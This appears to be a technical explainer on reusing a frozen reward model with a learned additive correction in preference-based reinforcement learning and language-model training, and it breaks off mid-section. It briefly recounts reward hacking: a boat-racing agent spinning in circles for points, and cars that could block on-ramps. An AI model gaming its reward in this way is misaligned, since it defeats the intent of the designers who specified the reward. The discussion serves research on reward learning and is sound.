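# Reusing a pre-trained reward model as a fixed term when learning a new reward

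## Learning a reward from comparisons, and ways to reuse an old one

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a chatbot learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score from a reward function. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, that learns from human judgements to score a state and action, or a whole response. Collecting those judgements takes time and money, so a developer who already has a reward model has a reason to reuse it when new feedback arrives. One way is to keep the old model fixed, add a trainable function to its output, and fit only that function to the new feedback.

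### Reward, return and policy

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. The aim, as Muslimani and Taylor set out in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

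G = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Because the return is a sum, many small rewards can outweigh one large one. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100, more than a single immediate reward of 50.

Designers often misjudge such sums. Muslimani and Taylor cite CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player should finish the course quickly. The agent earned the most reward by spinning its boat in a circle, even as the boat caught fire and crashed into others. In this failure, called reward hacking, the agent scores well on the specified reward through behaviour that its designer does not want. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe how a reward for high average speed could lead self-driving cars to block the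 on-ramps of a motorway. The usual remedy is to write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this cycle can work eventually, but that it is slow and depends on expertise in reinforcement learning that specialists in fields such as medicine or energy often lack.

Even a simple physical task is hard to score. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of a robot opening a door. If the robot is rewarded only when the door is open, it has very little to learn from, because early attempts almost never succeed. Rewarding progress means combining the door's angle, the distance to the handle and other aims into a single number, and agents find ways to exploit that combined reward.

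### Fitting a reward to people's choices

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor express as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this fact, and most later work follows the same loop:

1. The current policy acts, and the system picks two segments, which are short stretches of the resulting behaviour.
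2. A labeller watches both and chooses the better one, or marks them as equal. If the labeller cannot compare them, the system discards the pair.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict the choices collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The new policy behaves differently, which supplies fresh segments for step 1.

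Step 3 needs a link between scores and choices. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A, and R(B) likewise. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives the value of each item as its reward plus a random error, and picks the item that seems more valuable at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

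The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller made. With y = 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 for B and ½ for a tie, it reads:

loss = −y log P(A over B) − (1 − y) log P(B over A)

This is the cross-entropy loss. If R(A) = 3 and R(B) = 2, the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the optimiser makes a much larger adjustment in the second case.

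The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction if the two segments have equal length. Zeng and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit a set of comparisons equally well, unless one fixes the reward of some reference action. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them. The choice of zero and scale causes little trouble with one reward model, but it needs attention when a developer adds two rewards together.

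The loop can require little human labour. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned substantially on most of the seven games, but on several they did worse than agents trained on the real score. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that took one of the researchers less than an hour.

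Repeating the loop mattered. When the team collected all its labels at the start, some agents trained on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, because the early segments did not include the situations that a better player reaches. Freezing such a model later would preserve these gaps.

### The same steps for language models

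For a chatbot, the prompt takes the place of the state and the whole response takes the place of the action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in detail.

InstructGPT's developers took a language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output one number for a prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the common design as a small linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts with the pairwise loss above. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced the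 training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a fair share of their choices is effectively noise in the model's training.

Policy training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the language model before reinforcement learning. For prompt x and response y, the policy is then trained to maximise r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)), where β sets the penalty's strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained, though *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a weight of only 0.001 and suggests that the penalty may be unnecessary.

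### When new feedback arrives

A reward model may already exist when somebody wants slightly different behaviour. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) worked with a four-legged robot that had already learned to follow a person without bumping into them. The robot now also had to keep to the person's right. Comparisons about which side the robot keeps to contain little information about following or collisions, and there are seldom many of them. Marta and colleagues put typical robotics datasets at a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons.

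That is often too few to train another reward model from nothing. Hejna and Sadigh cite a figure of 25,000 comparisons for PEBBLE, a standard preference-learning algorithm, to learn to open a drawer. At three to five seconds per answer, this comes to between 21 and 35 hours of uninterrupted labelling for one drawer. A developer in this position has five options:

1. **Start again:** train a new reward model on the new comparisons alone.
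2. **Fine-tune all weights:** begin with the old model and let the new comparisons change any part of it.
3. **Keep the features:** hold the inner layers of the old network fixed and retrain its output layer.
4. **Add a small adapter:** freeze the old weights and train a small number of extra weights inside the network.
5. **Freeze and correct:** leave the whole old model alone and train a separate function to add to its score.

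Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the labelling needed when the old model suits the new task. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier manipulation tasks, looking for weights that could be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. They then solved almost all of their six new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons PEBBLE used. Muslimani and Taylor started with data that was easier to collect. They first trained on 50,000 steps of mostly random behaviour, to which they assigned the lowest possible reward, and then continued with ordinary feedback.

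*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compares frozen with fine-tuned features. With the paper's own method, frozen features gave more accurate rewards, especially when there were few comparisons. With a rival method, the choice made little difference when comparisons were few. For language models, one of the baselines in *CSPF* (2026) is a new prediction head that takes a frozen reward model's internal features and old score as inputs.

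Marta and colleagues used an adapter to prevent reward forgetting, the loss of earlier, correct scores when a reward model learns from new feedback. The adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where W stays fixed and B and A are thin matrices. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries, while B and A of rank 16 have 8,192 in total.

Freezing and correcting takes the simplest mathematical form:

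total reward(s, a) = r0(s, a) + g(s, a)

Here r0 is the frozen reward and g is the correction. The developer puts the total reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, computes the same cross-entropy loss, and updates only g. The developer then trains the policy on the total reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for robots, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it to repair faulty rewards. In the repair method, g starts at zero, so the agent at first pursues only the old objective.

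The equation alone does not restrict what the true reward can be. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe, any true reward equals the old reward plus some correction, because g can be the difference between them. Learning g therefore needs fewer labels only if g is simpler than the full reward. This is plausible for the robot that should walk on the right, where the old reward already covers following and avoiding collisions, but much less plausible if the old reward is wrong nearly everywhere.

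A correction also needs only the number the old model outputs, whereas fine-tuning and adapters need access to its weights. The frozen reward can therefore be a neural network, a few lines of code or a system whose inner workings the developer cannot see.

### Where frozen rewards come from

A pre-trained reward can come from earlier preference training, which produces the kind of model described so far, or from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrated actions would be likely choices. Cao and colleagues trained such rewards on 50 demonstrations for tasks where the agent had direct access to positions, and on 100 for tasks where it worked from images. This approach requires someone who can demonstrate the behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues note is difficult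 for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

The last source of a fixed reward is code. For a car that must reach a goal, Cao and colleagues sketch a hand-written reward of 10 near the goal, −1 close to an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. In their manipulation experiments, the hand-written reward was the negative of two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target. They also asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to write reward code from a description of the task, kept the best of five candidates and froze it. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to software assistants. A fixed default score preserves generic behaviour, and the system learns only how a particular user differs from that default, because one user gives too little feedback to learn everything from scratch.

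Some methods add rewards this way without freezing either one. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) sums a reward that a language model writes as code and one that a neural network learns from comparisons, but it keeps revising the code during training. Its results are therefore evidence about adding two rewards, and only indirectly about keeping one of them fixed.

The best-tested frozen rewards thus include hand-written ones, and a reward's origin affects the results. When the agent in Cao and colleagues' simulated manipulation tasks had direct access to positions, corrections worked best on top of reward code from GPT-5 and somewhat worse on top of rewards inferred from demonstrations. When the agent had to work from images, the rewards inferred from demonstrations did best, probably because the policy could also reuse the image-processing layers trained with them. Neither Cao and colleagues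 nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze a reward model from earlier preference training. A correction that works on a distance formula may not work on a network trained on comparisons, whose errors may lie in quite different places, so every result about frozen rewards has to be reported with the kind of reward used.

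## What the correction learns when the old reward is held fixed

Although the developer updates only the correction g, the frozen reward r0 still determines which labels change it, and by how much.

### The push from each label

Write r0(A) for the frozen reward summed over segment A, and g(A) for the correction summed over the same segment. The total reward then predicts that the labeller will prefer A with probability

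p = σ(Δ0 + Δg), where Δ0 = r0(A) − r0(B) and Δg = g(A) − g(B)

Only Δg can change during training. The cross-entropy loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), with y = 1 for A and 0 for B as before. The derivative of −log σ(x) is −(1 − σ(x)), and the derivative of −log(1 − σ(x)) is σ(x), so:

d loss / dΔg = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y

Gradient descent changes Δg in proportion to y − p, the error of the current total reward. This error is the labeller's choice minus the probability of A under that reward. The frozen reward r0 affects the update only through p. If r0 already predicts a label with near certainty, that label barely changes g.

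Suppose the frozen reward scores segment A 1.5 above segment B, and the correction g is still zero. Their sum gives A a 0.82 probability of being preferred. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.20 and the gradient on the score difference has size 0.18. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient has size 0.82, in the opposite direction. In this example, the gradient is about four and a half times as large for the unexpected label as for the expected one.

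Now suppose many people compare this pair and 70% pick B. The average push starts at 0.30 − 0.82 = −0.52 and shrinks to zero when the total difference reaches log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which gives A a probability of 0.30. The frozen reward contributes +1.5, so an unpenalised correction must contribute −2.35. A reward model trained from scratch would only have to reach −0.85, so the frozen reward makes this pair harder to fit. If 82% of people had picked A instead, the average push would have been zero from the start. The correction would have had nothing to learn from the pair, while a new model would have had to learn the full difference of 1.5.

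If everyone picks B, the loss has no minimum, because making Δg more negative always lowers it. Δg keeps falling until training ends, unless a penalty on g or a bound on its output stops it.

A comparison also doesn't determine which steps in the segments the correction should change. In Cao and colleagues' robot experiments, each segment lasted 50 steps, so an advantage of only 0.03 per step would produce the gap of 1.5. The correction could supply its −2.35 by lowering the reward for every step of A by 0.0235 and raising it for every step of B by the same amount, or by taking 2.35 off a single bad step in A. The loss is the same either way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this problem underspecified, and they add a penalty that favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one.

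### The same arithmetic in statistics and boosting

In statistics, an offset is a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Medical researchers use offsets to update old risk models. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a model of five-year mortality from 55,593 patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, and tested it on patients diagnosed later. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but its average predicted risk was off in some groups. One remedy was to enter the old model's score into a new logistic regression as an offset and fit only an intercept, a constant added to every patient's score. This generally brought the average error close to zero.

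The offset loss for rewards has the same form, but the simplest medical repair, adding a constant to every segment's score, has no effect here. The constant cancels when a labeller compares two segments, so the correction has to depend on the behaviour.

Boosting is a closer parallel. A boosting algorithm builds a predictor as a sum of small functions and fits each new function to the errors of the sum so far. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Adaptation via Model Interpolation and Boosting for Web Search Ranking*, started from an existing search ranker and adapted it to people's names and to Korean queries. Suppose document i should rank above document j, and their current scores are s(i) and s(j). The derivative of their pairwise loss with respect to the score difference is

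−1 / (1 + exp(s(i) − s(j)))

This is −(1 − p), the same error as above with y = 1. Their algorithm multiplies it by how much swapping the two documents would improve ranking quality, so serious mistakes count for more. *A Fast Sampling Gradient Tree Boosting Framework* (2019) shows that LogitBoost, a boosting method for yes-or-no classification, has the gradient 2(p − y). The factor of two comes only from how LogitBoost converts scores into probabilities.

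Boosting adds many functions in turn, whereas a reward correction is usually one network that keeps changing. Gao and colleagues found that boosting with decision trees did best on most test sets that resembled the training data, but its performance fell sharply on newer queries, where a simple weighted average of an old and a new ranker held up better. A flexible correction may still have the same weakness, because policy training produces behaviour that nobody has yet compared.

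*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) directly tests whether the trainable part leaves alone what the frozen part already predicts. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training sets for this task contain shortcuts. For instance, the people who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by inserting "not". He and colleagues trained a classifier on limited information, such as the second sentence alone, then froze it and trained a full classifier on the sum of the two sets of scores. They derived that the full classifier's gradient is zero where the frozen classifier predicts perfectly, and the same as in ordinary training where the frozen classifier gives every answer the same probability.

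They then added a clue that revealed the right answer during training but not during testing. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way became much less accurate when most examples contained the clue. Classifiers trained beside a frozen one stayed about as accurate however common the clue was, as expected from the gradient if the frozen classifier had learned the clue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses the same arrangement without specifying the shortcuts in advance. A weak model learns them during its own training and is then frozen while the main model trains.

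This selectivity makes training slower. He and colleagues trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, for 8 passes through the data instead of 4, and their other models for 80 instead of 30. They also note that the effective amount of training data shrinks. A developer with a good frozen reward should expect the same, because most new labels will agree with r0 and only the minority that disagree will change g much.

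He and colleagues discard the frozen classifier after training because they want a classifier without its shortcuts. A reward developer has to keep both r0 and g. For example, if r0 rewards a robot for following a person without collisions and g has learned only that the robot should keep to the right, g alone gives no reward for avoiding a collision.

A frozen reward with a zero correction starts with all of r0's predictions, but not every fixed term in a loss provides such a head start. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives DPO's score for a response y to a prompt x as β log π(y|x) − β log πref(y|x). The reference policy πref is fixed, but developers normally start π as a copy of it, so the two terms cancel and every pair starts with a probability of 0.5.

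### Where an advantage could come from

Given unlimited data and an unrestricted correction g, the fitted total of r0 and g makes the same predictions as a model trained from scratch. This is true even if r0 is random or the exact opposite of what people want, because some correction turns any r0 into the true reward. The algebra alone therefore does not support the usual argument for freezing, which is that the old reward supplies most of the answer and the new labels need to supply only the rest.

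When the reward is a table with one entry for each state and action, freezing r0 and learning g is equivalent to fine-tuning r0. Raising an entry of g by 0.1 raises the total reward by 0.1, just as raising the same entry of r0 would. Gradient descent on g, starting from zero, therefore produces the same total reward at each step as gradient descent on an unfrozen copy of r0. The same is true if r0 and g are weighted sums of the same features. The two methods differ when r0 and g are different kinds of function, such as a distance formula and a neural network, or when both are networks with separate weights.

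Any advantage must therefore come from something else in the training set-up, possibly the starting point. When g starts at zero, the total initially ranks everything as r0 does, right or wrong. In a table, entries that no comparison involves keep their old values. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because adjusting g for one segment also changes it on other behaviour. The starting point matters less as labels accumulate. In the example above, the total difference ends at −0.85 whether it began at 1.5 or at zero.

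A penalty or bound on g has a more lasting effect, because it continues to favour totals near r0 however long training runs.

Fewer labels may also suffice if the correction is simpler than the full reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a reward can produce very poor behaviour and still need changes at only a few steps. The correction's simplicity depends on the form of r0 as well as its general quality. In one of Cao and colleagues' walking tasks, for example, the true reward multiplies a posture score by a term that rises with speed, so a simulated walker that stands still earns one sixth of the maximum. Their hand-written frozen reward only penalised leaning, which left g to add the reward for moving forward. GPT-5's reward code used the right quantities (speed, uprightness and height) but added them, so standing still earned half the maximum. The correction had to cancel part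 of that reward before it could encourage walking. Agents learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with the leaning penalty, even though the penalty captures much less of the task.

When Cao and colleagues cut each round of feedback from 50 comparisons to 5, the success rate of PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward, fell below 60%. Corrections to hand-written rewards and to GPT-5's rewards still reached at least 85%. Corrections to rewards inferred from demonstrations performed poorly, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of situations in the demonstrations. These results support the claim that a suitable frozen reward reduces the number of labels needed. They do not show that this is because the correction is simpler, since the frozen reward also changed where the robot went.

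The remaining possible explanation is r0's effect on exploration. The policy trains on r0 before anyone has labelled any segments. A robot rewarded for moving its gripper towards a button soon produces segments in which the gripper is near the button, and a labeller can judge those more easily than aimless movement. When Cao and colleagues set r0 to zero, their method at first did worse than PEBBLE. They attribute this to PEBBLE's initial phase of exploration without any task reward, which their method omits because it relies on r0 for early guidance. Part of the benefit of a good frozen reward in their other experiments therefore comes from directing this early behaviour, and a developer might get some of that benefit by other means.

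Early guidance from the frozen reward, r0, can also fail. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the plain offset loss on tasks where r0 led to reward hacking, such as traffic control and insulin dosing. In these tasks, r0 misdirects the policy and also determines which segments labellers see. They found that r0 gave too little guidance for the method to learn a good correction, even after it had collected many comparisons.

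### What comparisons cannot reveal about constants and scale

A constant added to the reward at every step cancels when two segments of equal length are compared, so if r0 contains one, the correction will not remove it. This is harmless if every episode has the same length. If an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging it, and a negative one rewards the agent for finishing quickly. A developer who freezes a reward for such a task has to check the reward's zero point separately.

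For language models, a similar ambiguity applies to each prompt. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Even if the fitted totals rank the responses to each prompt correctly, they may not give a meaningful comparison between responses to different prompts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of every transition that can occur, if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known level of noise and compare trajectory segments of every possible length. This includes the reward's additive constant, because a single step can be compared with an empty segment.

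Comparing only whole episodes leaves the reward more ambiguous. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete episode, these additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts equally, so comparing complete episodes cannot reveal the change. The 50-step segments in Cao and colleagues' experiments avoid this particular ambiguity, because segments with different start and end states shift by different amounts.

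Unlike a constant, the reward's scale can be inferred from how inconsistently labellers choose. If 70% of people pick B, the Bradley–Terry model implies a difference of −0.85. If a perfectly consistent judge always picks B, any negative difference fits. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Real labellers may not fit that form, in which case the fitted scale reflects the mismatch as well as the reward.

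The scale of a frozen reward r0 determines how hard it is for new labels to override it. The table shows the pair from the worked example with r0 multiplied by three different numbers. The ranking is the same in every row.

| r0 multiplied by | Frozen difference | Predicted chance of A | Push if labeller picks A | Push if labeller picks B | Δg needed if 70% pick B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
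| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.82 | −2.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.998 | −6.85 |

At a tenth of the scale, the frozen reward hardly affects the prediction and g has to learn almost everything. At four times the scale, labels that agree with r0 have almost no influence, and overturning r0 takes a correction nearly three times as large as before. A hand-written reward may be in metres, points or dollars, so its original scale has no particular connection to how consistently people choose.

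Cao and colleagues rescale r0 for this reason, but their paper gives two different formulas. In the main text, they subtract the mean of r0 and divide by its standard deviation. In the appendix, they subtract nothing and divide only when the standard deviation is above 1. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons of equal length, but the division can matter a great deal. If a reward has a standard deviation of 0.01, the appendix's formula leaves it unchanged, while the main text's formula raises it to about 1. According to the appendix, its version left all the reported experiments unchanged. Anyone repeating the work needs to check which formula the code uses.

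Medical statisticians correct a badly scaled model by estimating an intercept and a slope that multiplies the old score. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that a slope below 1 means the old coefficients are larger than the new data support. A positive slope cannot change the order in which the old model ranks patients, so it corrects overconfidence but not a wrong ranking. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* includes a method that addresses both. It first rescales the old coefficients, then uses the result as an offset and fits penalised changes to individual coefficients. A reward developer could similarly fit one multiplier for r0 before freezing it and training g.

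### Giving the correction the frozen reward's value

Cao and colleagues handle part of this inside the correction. Their network receives the state, the action and the current value of r0:

total reward(s, a) = r0(s, a) + g(s, a, r0(s, a))

When g sees the same state and action as r0, adding r0's output as an input gives g no new information, since g could in principle compute it. But the extra input makes some corrections much easier to learn. For example, g = −0.5 r0 makes the total half the old reward, and g = −2 r0 reverses the old reward's sign. The correction could also cancel any increase in r0 above a certain level, which would help if very high scores usually came from a loophole. In image-based tasks, the extra input can carry new information, because r0 may use measured positions while g works from camera images.

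Cao and colleagues also froze a reversed reward, the negative of a useful hand-written one. On a button-pressing task for a robot arm, an agent trained on the reversed reward alone could not learn the task, but an agent trained with a correction reached 100% success. For the first 30,000 steps, the total reward came mainly from the misleading term. By 50,000 steps, after about 500 comparisons at the experiment's usual rate, the total agreed with nearly all the true preferences. Cao and colleagues explain that the network learned to associate low values of r0 with preferred behaviour. A reversed reward is still informative because it distinguishes better behaviour from worse, although with the wrong sign.

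On a second task, unlocking a door, the correction also reduced the harm from the reversed reward, but the agent learned more slowly than with PEBBLE, which had no frozen reward. The agent had to act on misleading scores while the correction was being learned. These tests varied the frozen reward but always kept the extra input, so they do not measure how much of the recovery depended on that input.

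## Whether new labels judge the whole behaviour or only a new aspect

With enough comparisons, the total reward comes to agree with the labels, even if the frozen reward started with the wrong sign. Whether that helps depends on the question the labellers answered. For example, suppose the robot that follows a person must now also keep to the person's right. A developer could ask "Which clip shows better behaviour overall?" or "In which clip does the robot keep further to the right?" Both questions produce the same kind of data, a pair of clips and a choice, but only the first is about the total reward. If the developer fits the total reward to answers about position alone, it will no longer reflect the other parts of the behaviour, such as following the person.

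Language-model researchers often deliberately ask for ratings of a single aspect. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared chatbots by telling one language model to rate only harmlessness and another to rate only helpfulness, meaning whether an answer dealt with the question, even if the answer was harmful. Clear instructions for a crime would score badly on harmlessness and well on helpfulness.

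### How labels on one aspect erase the old reward

The argument against using the offset loss with such labels has three steps:

1. With enough labels and no penalty on the correction, the offset loss drives the total to match the labels, whatever the frozen reward was.
2. Labellers who answer a question about the new aspect choose by that aspect alone, so their labels contain nothing about the old objective.
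3. Wherever labels are plentiful, the total reward therefore becomes the reward for the new aspect. The correction has learned that reward minus r0, so adding r0 back merely cancels the subtraction.

Suppose again that the frozen reward scores segment A 1.5 above segment B and that 70% of labellers prefer B, which corresponds to a difference of −0.85, but that they now judge only the new aspect. If the developer wants the two objectives to count equally, the intended difference is

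0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.85 = +0.33

and A should win. The offset loss gives −0.85, so B wins. With weights that add up to 1, B should win only if the new aspect has a weight above about 0.64.

The problem is clearest in pairs that are equal on the new aspect. Suppose the robot keeps right in both clips but bumps into the person in clip B, so r0 scores A 1.5 higher. Labellers who consider only the robot's position mark a tie or split evenly. The offset loss then trains the correction until the total difference is zero, which cancels the whole collision penalty. With equal weights, the difference should have been 0.75. Discarding ties prevents this, unless labellers have to choose and pick at random.

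Each step can fail in practice, and the failure sometimes protects the old reward. A penalty on the correction or a short training run can keep the total from reaching −0.85. The total passes through +0.33 on its way from 1.5 to −0.85, but the balance between old and new then depends on when training stopped rather than on a chosen weight. Labellers may also let overall quality influence their answers about one aspect, which brings part of the old objective back into the labels.

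The harm also depends on how often the aspects disagree. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted disagreements with helpfulness in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities. Correctness favoured a different response from helpfulness in 2.7% of pairs, coherence in 6.7%, complexity in 20.2% and brevity in 77.4%. Training on correctness labels alone would probably preserve most of helpfulness by accident, but training on brevity labels alone would not.

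Training a language model on labels for one aspect can make it much worse on another. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a model with DPO on safety labels alone. Its rate of harmless answers rose from 47% to 90%, but its win rate for helpfulness fell from 50% to 36%. Training on helpfulness labels alone raised the win rate to 68% and cut the harmless rate to 30%. These models had no frozen reward, but DPO penalised them for moving away from a reference policy, and that penalty did not protect the aspect the labels left out. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern on synthetic data, where DPO on one objective's labels ignored the other objective.

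One remedy is to leave r0 out of the loss. The developer fits a separate reward to the new labels and adds it to r0, with a chosen weight, only when training the policy. Another is to keep r0 in the loss but change its sign.

### Three places for a frozen reward

L is the log-odds of the labels (−0.85 in the example), and Δh is the difference in score given by a trained model that will be used without r0. The table compares three ways of putting r0 into a preference loss, using the same pair and equal weights.

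| Placement | Difference that training fits to L | What the developer deploys | Deployed difference | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add r0 and keep it | Δ0 + Δg | r0 + g | −0.85 | Judgements of the whole behaviour |
| Add r0, then discard it | Δ0 + Δg | g alone | −2.35 | Judgements that mix the wanted quality with a bias captured by r0 |
| Subtract r0 | (Δh − 0.5 Δ0) / 0.5 | h alone | +0.33 | Judgements of the new aspect only |

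The signs can seem backwards because adding r0 inside the loss leaves it out of the trained part, which has to supply only the remainder. If r0 is subtracted instead, the trained part absorbs r0 to make up for the subtraction. Tsoi and Dönmez deliberately reverse the sign of a reward for long answers to train a model to write shorter ones.

A developer who wants a model to absorb a reward should check this sign. *DPO-F+* (2025) trains a language model to write feedback on code repairs. Its loss adds the score of a frozen reward model, trained on the same comparisons, to the language model's own score. By the algebra above, the language model then learns less from the pairs that the reward model already predicts. Unless other terms in the loss compensate, it learns the reward implied by the labels minus the reward model's score.

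### Discarding a known bias

If the frozen term describes something unwanted, the aim is to discard it. He et al. trained a classifier alongside a frozen one that had learned shortcuts. They assume that the link between a shortcut and the right answer holds in the training data but not in later use. On one dataset, their classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% for always giving the most common answer. Shortcuts can therefore account for much of the information in the labels.

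When He and colleagues discarded the shortcut classifier, their main classifiers, particularly the less powerful ones, lost some accuracy on ordinary test data from the same source. A cruder method, which deletes every training example that the shortcut classifier gets right, reduced accuracy considerably more. He and colleagues also warn that a shortcut model can pick up useful information. For example, a classifier that uses which words occur but not their order misses part of the meaning but still captures some of it.

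The same difficulty arises with length. Suppose r0 measures only length and scores A 1.5 above B because A is longer. If 70% of labellers still pick B, the new term must score B 2.35 above A, which on its own corresponds to a 91% preference for B. That preference is right if labellers favour length for no good reason, but too strong if A's extra length contained useful detail.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to reward models for chatbots. They scored 4,000 responses with an ordinary reward model and found that longer responses tended to get higher scores. They then trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a bias model with 560 million, which was meant to learn the preference for length. During training, they multiplied the two models' outputs, which is the same as adding their logarithms. They also added random noise to the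 bias model's input, which obscured the meaning of the text and left length easier to detect. They discarded the bias model before training the policy.

Unlike He and colleagues, Shen and colleagues did not freeze the bias model before training the main model. Training both together saves a stage, but the loss no longer determines how the total score is split between them, because the total stays the same if one model's score rises by the amount the other's falls. The split depends on the models' difference in size, the noise and the learning rates. Shen and colleagues describe the bias model's learning rate as typically three times the main model's, although the rates they list for the experiment differ by a factor of only 1.6. Their main model's scores varied less with length, so the split worked at least partly. If the bias model is frozen first, a developer can inspect what it has learned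 before training another model alongside it.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The penalty differs from a discarded bias model, but both remove one known bias from a reward that may contain others. Lamparth also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifted the problem to another bias, even if the tester knows the true reward. The difference may appear only in the responses that the new policy produces.

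### Direct preference optimisation and the subtracted reward

The method with a subtracted reward is multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues built on DPO. DPO itself rests on an exact formula for the policy that best trades off a reward r against a KL penalty of strength β:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

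r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. If h(y) = β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)) and Δh = h(A) − h(B), the Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability of σ(Δh) of being preferred to B. DPO adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the labels, without reinforcement learning.

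MODPO adds a frozen reward in four steps:

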